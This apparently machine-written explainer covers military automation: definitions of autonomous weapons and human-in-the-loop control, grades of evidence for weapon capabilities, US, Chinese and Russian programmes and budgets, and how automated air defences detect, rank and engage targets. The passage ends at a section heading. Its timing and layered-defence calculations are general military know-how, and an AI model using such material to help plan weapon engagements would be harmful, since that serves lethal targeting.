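# Military research into automated defence, autonomous weapons, robot soldiers and soldier enhancement

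## What is being developed, and how can outsiders tell?

Military automation means giving machines and software work that soldiers, sailors and aircrew have done themselves. Land mines, and shipboard guns that fire by themselves at incoming missiles, predate the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Research now follows five broad lines.

Automated defence systems detect and track incoming missiles, shells, aircraft or drones, and can fire at them under rules preset by people. Autonomous weapon systems select and attack targets after someone has activated them, sometimes far from the unit that launched them. Decision-support systems give commanders rankings, recommendations or summaries but do not fire weapons. Uncrewed ground vehicles are wheeled, tracked or legged robots, remotely controlled or self-driving, that haul supplies, evacuate the wounded, clear mines and sometimes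 shoot. Soldier enhancement covers devices, drugs and biological changes meant to improve a person's performance rather than treat an injury or illness. These categories overlap. A ground robot with a machine gun may be an autonomous weapon, depending on whether a person picks its targets, and many automated defences count as autonomous weapons under the definitions below.

"Robotic soldier" is an especially ambiguous phrase. It can mean a machine that replaces a person, such as an armed ground robot, or a person who wears an exoskeleton (a frame or suit that supports or powers the wearer's movements) or uses a brain-computer interface (a device that reads signals from the nervous system, sends signals to it, or both). The hard problems in building robots are moving over rough ground and distinguishing combatants from civilians. Researchers working on devices for soldiers have to find out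 whether they help and whether they cause harm. A soldier in a powered suit still decides when to shoot. "Killer robot" is the popular name for an autonomous weapon, whether or not it looks human. As the Turkish broadcaster A News explained in November 2026, such weapons are defined by what they do.

Much of the recent urgency comes from the drone war in Ukraine. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that a single strike by a first-person-view drone (a small drone that a pilot flies through its camera) takes a team of three to six people. The strike also depends on a radio link that jamming, terrain or distance can cut. A drone that can finish its attack without the link, or a dozen drones under one operator, would ease both the demand for people and the reliance on the link.

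### Who decides: in, on and out of the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that military and arms-control definitions of an autonomous weapon depend mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A gun that follows one simple rule, such as firing at any object that is closing fast and will hit the ship, is autonomous if nobody has to choose the particular missile it shoots at. Engineers would ordinarily call that gun automated, because it follows fixed rules, and use "autonomous" for machines with more latitude, such as those that plan their own route or cope with surprises.

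People often describe the same distinctions by the human's position relative to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop an attack, but it goes ahead if they do nothing. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack once the weapon is active.

Human approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the person checks the machine's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough, can affect an officer reading a list of recommended targets or an operator with seconds to confirm a target marked on a screen. A weapon can therefore satisfy every formal test of human approval even if people approve its targets by reflex. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI, names over-reliance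 on outputs as a risk of decision-support systems.

### Two definitions and three drones

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, was the same except that it said "a human operator". The glossary expressly includes "operator-supervised" systems, which have a human on the loop, so an official can truthfully describe a weapon as both autonomous and under human supervision.

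The broad semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles and weapons with terminal guidance (software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight), as long as an operator chose the target. The operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general class of target, or a particular model of tank wherever it appears, does not qualify. The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Its main practical use is to determine which projects need senior officials' approval. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

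The ICRC, which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defining autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC explains that after a person activates the weapon, its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals, and a match with a generalised "target profile" triggers the force. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. The definition includes mines, which are crude examples, and some loitering munitions (armed drones that wait over an area and destroy themselves in striking a target). It also includes the close-in guns and active protection systems that shoot down projectiles just before they hit a ship or a vehicle. The ICRC excludes decision-support tools and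 weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigating or in locking on to a target that someone has already defined.

Applied to three drones, the definitions mostly agree.

| Case | Pentagon directive | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot flies the drone remotely and steers it into the target | Not autonomous; outside the directive if the operator guides the munition by hand | Not autonomous |
| An operator picks a target and the drone homes on it, even if the link drops | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
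| The drone searches an area and attacks whatever fits its target profile | Autonomous, with or without a supervisor | Autonomous |

The two definitions can classify the same weapon differently when the target is a group. Suppose a commander sends a swarm (a group of drones that share information and divide the work) against one particular formation of tanks, and the software decides which tank each drone hits. The directive would seem to class the swarm as semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's wording it looks more like an autonomous weapon, because a sensor match determines what gets hit. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of July 2026, describes a harder case, in which the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may then hunt down each tank as part of the original "group".

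A Russian drone that killed three people in southern Ukraine on 6 July 2026 is harder still to classify. It exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had directed the drone towards a specific location. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, two academics writing in Asia Times, think an AI system then picked the precise target on the approach, probably propane tanks, because it could recognise them. Ruberry (2026) is titled *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, but the directive supports that label only if the tanks were the target. If the station was the target, operators chose it and the software only refined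 the aim, which makes the drone semi-autonomous. The drone fits the ICRC's definition more readily, though someone could still argue that the station was a pre-defined target.

The case also shows how much a qualifier can matter. In August 2026, *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) quoted an ICRC official as saying that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield. It also reported that experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. Neither statement contradicts the Zaporizhzhia findings because, although three people died, the software was looking for an object, according to the published account.

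The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that no definition of autonomous weapons was generally accepted in international forums. A UN expert group has since drafted a characterisation that the ICRC (2026) calls workable.

### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

A pressure-sensitive mine contains no AI, and it "selects" whoever steps on it. Just Security's analysis gives a more elaborate example, the Israeli Harpy, a drone that could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s and arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Its target profile is a radar signal, which a weapon can match without machine learning. When the Pentagon revised its directive, an official said that not all autonomous weapons would have AI-enabled capabilities (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). AI widens the range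 of things a weapon can recognise, but often makes its behaviour less certain.

Much military AI does not select targets or fire weapons. It translates, plots routes, sorts imagery or keeps a drone on course when satellite navigation fails. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, used AI in semi-autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight and pick out targets after losing the signal, but operators had chosen the final target groups on their screens.

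CSIS disputes the usual boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons, arguing that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that assigns targets to drones, because the software selects the target and the drone only carries out that choice. CSIS has a point about function, because if a recommendation goes straight to a weapon without human approval, the software and the weapon together select and engage the target, whatever the software is called. Decision support remains a separate category as long as a person makes a real decision before the weapon is used.

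### Five grades of evidence

Definitions help only if someone can find out what a weapon does. Five grades describe how well outsiders know that it has a given capability:

- **Claimed:** an official, a manufacturer or an opponent asserts it.
- **Demonstrated:** observers have seen it work, in conditions that the developer or the military chose.
- **Independently tested:** a body with no stake in the sale has measured how it performs and how it fails.
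- **Fielded:** a military has made it available for operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments.
- **Confirmed in combat:** evidence that does not rest on one interested party shows it at work in an attack.

A weapon need not pass through these grades in order, since an army at war may field something that no independent body has tested. Each grade also applies to a capability, not a whole product. Russia's use of the V2U drone, for example, is graded separately from the drone's ability to find, choose and attack a target without an operator. Just Security's account of that ability relies on Ukrainian intelligence and on reports. A CSIS paper is inconsistent about it. The paper states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in the next sentence, and later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

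Outsiders can establish what a weapon can do without knowing how a military uses it. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets themselves, as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, its chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. The same drone could be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on its settings and the military's orders.

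### What each kind of source can establish

Manufacturers' statements establish what a product is supposed to do, which others can later check, but they are poor evidence of performance. Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. A company facing criticism, by contrast, has an incentive to play down what its product can do. In 2021 a report to the UN Security Council described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone being used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had operated autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and maintains that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. STM's denial deserves the same caution as an advertisement, but the lack of a data link does not prove autonomy either, because a drone can lose contact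 after an operator has picked its target.

Budget papers show what a government wants and roughly how much it wants to spend. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $54 billion for it. That is a striking change of priority, but the request may not be funded, and funding may not produce a working weapon. Planning memoranda are likewise good evidence of a plan and a deadline, but not of a working weapon. For example, the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* summarises an Army order of October 2026 to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missile fire, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028.

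Audits reveal more because auditors see internal records. Auditors can establish what a programme has spent, how late it is and whether promised trials took place, but rarely how the weapon performs against an enemy.

The best source on reliability is a test report, when a military releases one. Directive 3000.09 requires testing in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, so a useful report describes the jamming and decoys, gives the number of runs, and counts wrong targets as well as hits. The results apply to the version tested and may not hold after a software change, which is why the directive also calls for further testing after changes.

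Leaks and other unreleased documents can expose intentions that officials have not announced. Bloomberg reporters reviewed a targeting manual that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publicly disclose, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The manual describes a move from "human in the loop" systems to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both may be accurate, since the manual's chapter concerns the future and the official was describing the present. The manual cannot show whether any such system exists.

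Wreckage is physical evidence, so it is harder to dispute. Investigators can look for a processor powerful enough to recognise images, a radio and antennas through which an operator might have intervened, and readable code. The Insider's report on the Zaporizhzhia attack includes a photograph of an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer of this kind, from the Russian model of drone involved. Hardware shows what a weapon could have done, but what it did may depend on a few lines of software. According to the introduction to Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, a hard-to-detect variation in that software can separate full autonomy from complete human control, so Kallenborn proposes forensic checks after an attack. The party holding the debris may also have a stake in the result. Ukraine held it in Zaporizhzhia and has an obvious interest in the finding, although that does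 not make the finding wrong.

Combat video is the most plentiful source and, on the question of human control, usually the weakest. It can show that a strike happened and, with landmarks or other footage, where and when. But the three drones in the table above would look alike from the ground or through a second drone's camera, since each flies in, dives and explodes. The attacking drone's own camera adds little. A box around a vehicle means that software has detected or is tracking something, but a pilot may or may not have clicked on it a moment earlier. A picture that breaks up before impact could come from a hand-flown drone that met jamming, one homing on a target its operator had chosen, or one that never needed an operator. Any human approval happened off camera, at a control station or in an order issued before launch. Only mission logs, software settings or the crew's testimony would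 show how much control a person had, and the side that publishes the video generally keeps those to itself.

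## Which military programmes are publicly known, and what remains secret?

The United States publishes far more about its military automation than China or Russia, in budget papers, congressional reports and contract announcements. The main American effort is still hard to follow because the Pentagon has repeatedly renamed or reorganised it since 2023. It began as Replicator, became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and may end up as a new four-star command that Congress has not authorised.

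### What Replicator promised and delivered

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of uncrewed systems by August 2025. The systems were meant to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, and to be cheap enough to lose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), spreading combat power over many such machines makes it harder to destroy. It can also force an enemy to fire an interceptor that costs much more than its target.

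Hicks also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys equipment. In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), she and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman explain that promising weapons repeatedly failed to get from prototype to mass production, one of several "valleys of death" in defence procurement. An earlier scheme had field-tested 23 experimental projects, nine of which were mature enough to hand to the services. Replicator was meant to take such projects into mass production.

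The initiative missed its target, probably by a wide margin. The Congressional Research Service cites one former defence official who put the number of systems fielded by the summer of 2025 in the hundreds. That figure rests on a single source, and the Pentagon has released little information that could be used to correct it. Hicks and Sherman, who designed the initiative, stress that its "core" survived a change of president and party. They have an interest in saying so, but later budget requests do support their claim as far as funding is concerned.

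Replicator's individual drones therefore rate as "fielded", though their numbers are uncertain. The programme's more ambitious element was software to let different machines work together, which officials made a focus of the second round of purchases. The public record supports only a rating of "claimed" for this software. The Congressional Research Service thought swarming would probably need further advances in AI, communications or both.

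A second branch, Replicator 2, covered defence against small drones. In August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved its resources to a new body, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) absorbed the rest of Replicator. A short summary by the Royal Australian Air Force says DAWG concentrates on larger attack drones, while a separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small ones.

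Deliveries picked up in 2026. In July, Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). That office later announced that it had supplied Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems (ExecutiveGov, *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*, 2026). Nearly 95% of these items are defences against drones. The Army has separately delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones released from aircraft or vehicles, according to the product manager quoted in Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

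These systems count as fielded too, on the department's own figures. The totals do not establish how many are autonomous weapons.

### From $226 million to $54 billion

DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, some reports say the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion and others say $54.6 billion. The higher figure almost certainly includes $1 billion in the ordinary annual budget that the lower one omits.

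The larger part of the $54.6 billion request appears in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) ("Department of War" is now the Defense Department's secondary name). The overview lists $53.6 billion under the heading "Drone Dominance". This money is part of a $350 billion request that the administration wants Congress to pass separately. Puresource News divides the $54.6 billion into $1 billion of base budget and about $53 billion of this separate money. It is not a strong source, but its division fits the official document. If that division is right, about 98% of the $54.6 billion depends on the separate bill.

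The bill would use reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain spending and tax measures by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Hegseth told an Army conference in October that he needed roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treats that $50 billion as separate from the $53.6 billion. The department's overview puts the whole $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request, so Hegseth was probably rounding the same sum.

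Less than a third of it would buy uncrewed systems:

| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems for air, sea and land | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defending against enemy drones, at more than 250 sites | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software that lets machines work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Training, personnel and exercises | $4.3 billion | 8% |

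The increase from $226 million is also less extreme than it looks, because it compares a broad, multi-year fund with one year of a small office's budget. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including operations, training and maintenance, and that the group would have up to five years to spend it. Spread evenly over five years, the request would come to about $10.7 billion a year, which would still be an enormous increase.

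By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of it. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill in June with $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for the counter-drone task force. The committee called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Senate appropriators followed in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the task force, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* describes this as part of a wider move to put one-off requests into the regular budget.

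The senators object on practical grounds. Their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of an earlier reconciliation package almost a year after Congress passed it. Factories also need steady orders, and a stopgap budget extends annual funding but not reconciliation money. The Pentagon answers that it would buy heavily in the first years and then taper its orders, which would keep production lines open without oversupply, but this plan only works if the first large sum arrives.

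The reconciliation bill may not pass. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027. Defense Daily reported after Thanksgiving that Republicans expected the bill to stall before then. At the time, the government was running on a stopgap funding law due to expire on 11 December, and another was likely to follow.

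### A command without a law

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command has a similar problem. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included such a four-star command in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Hegseth announced his own version on 30 September. He wants the command to have powers like those of a military service, so that the people who use drones can also direct how the Pentagon buys and modifies them.

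The headlines *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* (The Straits Times) and *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) presented the command as already created, but Vincent's article explains that the department still needed legislation. Hegseth did set up Project Agincourt at once, a team with about a year to prepare for the command. Its chief executive is Owen West, on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief.

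The reorganisation continued in October. *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group* (UA.News, citing Breaking Defense) reported that the Pentagon was incorporating DAWG into a Task Force Autonomous Warfare under Special Operations Command, to support Agincourt. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that Hegseth also wants each service to set up its own component of the new Autonomous Warfare Command.

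On 30 November West and Strasiser issued a one-page memo setting 1 October 2027 as the deadline for "initial operational capability", when the command could begin work, though probably well short of full strength. Vincent (2026) obtained a copy and reports the earlier deadlines in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The services were to receive direction on robotics careers by 4 December. Talks with Congress about the command's powers are due by the end of the month, and the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

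According to the memo, if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That might allow a task force to do much of the work under another name, but it would not provide money or the statutory authority that Vincent describes as necessary for a new combatant command (there are now 11). *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that start-up funds depend on the same doubtful reconciliation bill. Negotiators were still working on the defence policy bill in early December, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support for the command in that bill as weak.

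Project Agincourt exists and has staff, but the command itself is only planned. Any capability that officials attribute to the command is best graded as "claimed".

### What other states have shown

The most visible evidence of China's programmes is the military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025. It included stealthy uncrewed combat aircraft, two very large underwater drones, four-legged robots on vehicles, and laser and microwave weapons for use against drones. Organisers said that the equipment on display was in active service, but most of it went past on trucks. The parade shows that China can build the hardware and wants the world to see it. It does not show whether the aircraft can choose targets or the underwater drones can navigate for weeks without help, so those functions are rated as claimed.

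Chinese swarms have a somewhat better record. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and in 2020 it released footage of drones leaving a 48-tube launcher on a truck. The company has therefore demonstrated mass launch and formation flight, though under conditions it chose. Video may not show whether drones are dividing up a search among themselves or flying routes programmed in advance.

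The third kind of Chinese evidence is procurement notices, some of which the People's Liberation Army posts online. Analysts have found requests for robot dogs that scout in groups and for drones that track targets by themselves. A notice is good evidence of what a unit wanted at a given time, and an award notice also names a supplier. Neither proves that the equipment was delivered, and the most sensitive purchases presumably never appear.

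Russia publishes less about its programmes, but wreckage of its weapons can be examined in Ukraine. The Lancet, a loitering munition made by Kalashnikov's subsidiary Zala, is confirmed to have been used in combat. That does not establish whether it can find targets unaided, and the same question remains for the V2U drone. In November 2025, Russia announced that it had formed a separate branch for uncrewed systems.

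Ukraine created its Unmanned Systems Forces in 2024. Its defence ministry said in 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones that year. Terminal guidance, the best-established form of AI on Ukrainian drones, is already fielded. Ukraine advertises much of its work, partly to attract money and suppliers, but it has reason to hide the details from Russia, so public descriptions tend to be enthusiastic and vague.

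Israel has the longest record. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, the radar-hunting drone described earlier, has been in service for decades, and Israel exported it to several countries, including China in the 1990s. The Israeli military says much less about the software that recommends targets to its officers, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews.

Turkey's Kargu-2 is also fielded as a drone, but whether it attacked autonomously in Libya remains disputed. The Turkish company Baykar reported in November 2025 that its uncrewed jet, Kızılelma, had shot down a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile. The company's footage supports grading the missile shot as "demonstrated", but does not establish how much the aircraft did without its operators.

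Britain is unusually explicit about its planned spending. Alongside the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised to spend more than £4 billion on autonomous systems and to connect sensors and weapons through a "digital targeting web" by 2027. These are commitments, so the targeting web rates as claimed. In a joint trial in England in April 2023, Britain, Australia and the United States demonstrated that a mixed group of drones and ground vehicles could detect and track targets, and that engineers could update the AI models in flight.

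Elsewhere in Europe, much of the public information comes from companies. Helsing, based in Munich, said in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine, on top of an earlier order for 4,000 of another model. The size of the order suggests that a buyer took the product seriously, but the claim that its software can find a target again when jamming cuts the radio link needs separate evidence. France set up a defence ministry agency for AI in 2024, which suggests that AI is a priority but reveals little about any particular weapon.

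### Companies and their contracts

Contract announcements help identify who builds these systems, provided it is clear what stage the deal has reached. The Congressional Research Service lists the products that officials confirmed they had selected for Replicator, including AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 loitering munition, two Anduril drones (the Altius-600 and Ghost-X) and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. Anduril's Dive-LD underwater vehicle and Fortem's DroneHunter, which catches other drones, were reportedly also chosen. Seven more companies were to supply software for autonomy and control. We can't tell from these selections how many units the Pentagon bought.

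The Drone Dominance programme runs competitions for small drones. Vector, a start-up in Utah, came fourth in the long-range strike category of the second round in September, and Defense Daily reports that this entitled it to an award to build 5,000 drones. In December 2025 the Army announced that the programme would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each, which suggests they are simple machines. "Drone Dominance" in a headline may refer either to this programme or to the $53.6 billion budget heading of the same name, which covers far more.

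The largest contract figures are often the least informative about actual spending. In September the counter-drone task force signed ten contracts with a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion to protect defence sites in the United States. The ceiling is the most that the government may order, and actual orders may come to a small fraction of it. Until the government places orders, the companies mainly have permission to compete for work.

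Some military contracts supply equipment to another country. In July 2025, Auterion, a software company with offices in the United States and Europe, said it would send 33,000 drone guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million. The kits guide a drone during its final approach to a target. The announcement is useful because it includes the product, quantity and buyer, but delivery numbers and hit rates would have to come from other sources.

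Suppliers can also influence what the Pentagon decides it needs. In his September speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which is to identify the technologies the military must master. Vincent reports that its directors will include Palmer Luckey of Anduril and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. Both know the technology well, but Anduril also sells drones to the Pentagon, which is a good reason to compare the project's conclusions with independent test results when any appear.

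### What stays hidden

US public documents leave out important details of some military programmes. The Department of War's overview refers readers to classified material for more on Drone Dominance. It also requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", explaining only that the money will accelerate disruptive capabilities. That is more than ten times DAWG's 2026 budget, and the public cannot tell whether it would pay for weapons, cyber operations or something else.

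Some members of Congress also complained that they could not get basic information about Replicator, and the Pentagon was reportedly arranging briefings in response. Hicks had said that the department would disclose details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing". There is a legitimate military reason for secrecy, since China could prepare to jam or outrun a drone if it knew the drone's range and radio frequencies. But secrecy also protects a programme that is late or does not work, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

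Approvals are even less visible than budgets. Under the Pentagon's directive, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the deputy secretary can waive this review for "urgent military need". The department does not publish a list of weapons that have passed the review, failed it or had it waived. A weapon's absence from public documents could therefore mean that nobody built it, that officials classed it as semi-autonomous and exempt, or that they approved it in secret.

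Even less is public about Chinese and Russian programmes than about American ones. China publishes a total defence budget, about 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025, but no line for autonomous weapons. Russia classifies a large share of its federal spending. Neither country has a counterpart to the US Congressional Research Service, which publishes figures on delivery shortfalls in American programmes. American failures are therefore easier to find than Chinese ones, but this does not mean that China has fewer.

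Confident statements about which country leads deserve little weight, because a proper comparison would need delivery numbers and test results for similar tasks, and neither Beijing nor Moscow publishes them. A speaker at a Brookings event (2025) argued that China could out-produce the United States because its government can direct industry towards a goal. He may well be right, and output matters a great deal in a war that uses up drones by the thousand, but high output is little evidence that the drones can recognise a camouflaged vehicle under jamming. A ranking by spending would have to compare an American request that Congress may reject with Chinese sums that outsiders cannot see. A ranking by combat experience would favour Ukraine and Russia, but their experience is mostly with small drones at short range, which may count for less across the distances of the Pacific.

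## How do automated defences decide when to fire?

Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first automated defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences and found that the operating principle had hardly changed since the Mark 56, although radars and computers had improved greatly.

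### From radar contact to launch

The sequence has seven steps: detect, track, classify, rank, assign, fire and assess. A radar sends out radio signals and detects an object from the reflections. Repeated reflections give the object's position, speed and heading, which a computer uses to predict its path.

Automated defences can classify an object as a threat without establishing what it is. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships at close range, checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed is between two preset limits, which the crew can adjust. The gun fires only at objects that meet all three conditions.

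Larger systems often add an "identification, friend or foe" (IFF) check, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An aircraft that does not answer is not necessarily an enemy, because it may be an airliner or have a broken transponder. Crews also enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system so that it can work out where it is safe to fire. Close-in guns such as Phalanx seldom have IFF.

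The computer then ranks the threats. A close-in gun generally takes whichever object will arrive soonest. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and uses this to decide whether stopping it is worth an interceptor. Its success rate therefore depends on which rockets are counted. Suppose that militants fire 100 rockets, the software predicts that 60 will hit open ground, and the battery stops 36 of the other 40. It has stopped 90% of the rockets it engaged, but 36% of those launched. A rocket that the software wrongly predicts will hit open ground does not count as a failed interception, even if it hits a house.

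Next, the system matches each target with a launcher and calculates where the interceptor should meet it. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets but engage only about 36 at once, so in a large enough attack it must choose which targets to engage. Britain's Rapier took six seconds from detection to launch. After firing, the radar checks whether the target is still coming and whether there is time for another shot.

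The operator's part in this sequence depends on the mode, roughly as follows:

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Vehicle protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, track | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Classify, rank, assign | Machine proposes; operator can intervene | Machine, with operator watching | Machine |
| Fire | Operator approves each launch | Machine, unless operator aborts | Machine, too fast for anyone to stop |
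| Assess, fire again | Operator approves any new launch | Machine, unless operator aborts | Machine |

In all three columns, people decide beforehand whether to switch the system on and what limits to set. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally operate with a human on the loop. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, and Iron Dome can operate in either mode, depending on the threat. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, has a fully automatic mode used only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. These descriptions date from 2017, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little public information to compare the rules in detail.

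### How many seconds are left for a person?

Suppose a radar first detects a missile 20 km from its target. The system takes 8 seconds to establish a reliable track, and the interceptor takes 10 seconds to reach the missile. The rest of the missile's flight time is available for deciding whether to fire.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it arrives | 67 s | 22 s |
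| Tracking | 8 s | 8 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 10 s | 10 s |
| Left for a person | 49 s | 4 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the operator's decision time from 49 seconds to 4, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take just as long as before. The operator no longer has time to look at the IFF result and call another unit, and can do little more than agree with the system.

This time budget is generous because it allows for interception at the last possible moment. An interceptor that averages 600 m/s will be 6 km away after 10 seconds. Tracking and this flight take 18 seconds in total. The slower missile reaches the 6 km point after 47 seconds, which leaves 29 seconds for a decision. The faster one gets there after about 16 seconds, so the defenders would have to intercept it less than 6 km away, even if they took no time to decide. They would have time for a second shot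 after a miss only against the slower missile.

Each extra 10 km of detection range gives a battery 11 more seconds of warning against the faster missile. This is a good reason to connect the battery to aircraft, satellites and other radars, which can detect missiles from farther away.

Active protection systems on armoured vehicles have very little time to detect an incoming projectile and fire rockets or a shotgun-like blast at it. According to a report that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite, a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from as close as 10 metres. All 17 models that Boulanin and Verbruggen studied run the whole sequence without human approval, although the crew can switch them off.

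Israel used one such system, Trophy, in Gaza in 2014, and its military reported losing far fewer vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. This evidence comes from combat, but it was reported by the military that used the system and compares two different wars. The explosive countermeasures can also injure people near the vehicle. This risk concerned the US military, although Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties in 2014.

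### What a second layer adds

Defenders often place one system behind another. If each of two systems stops 80% of the missiles that reach it, and their failures are independent, the first lets through 20 of 100 missiles and the second lets through 4 of those 20.

Assuming that the layers fail independently is a strong assumption, because the same decoy may fool both or both may rely on the same radar track. If the second layer misses half of the missiles that got past the first, 10 get through instead of 4.

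Testing each layer separately might not reveal this problem. The second layer would still stop 80% of all missiles if it stopped 87.5% of those that the first layer can stop and 50% of the rest. Only a test of both layers against the same difficult targets would expose the weakness. Both calculations assume that neither layer runs out of interceptors.

### Sentry guns and the missing time pressure

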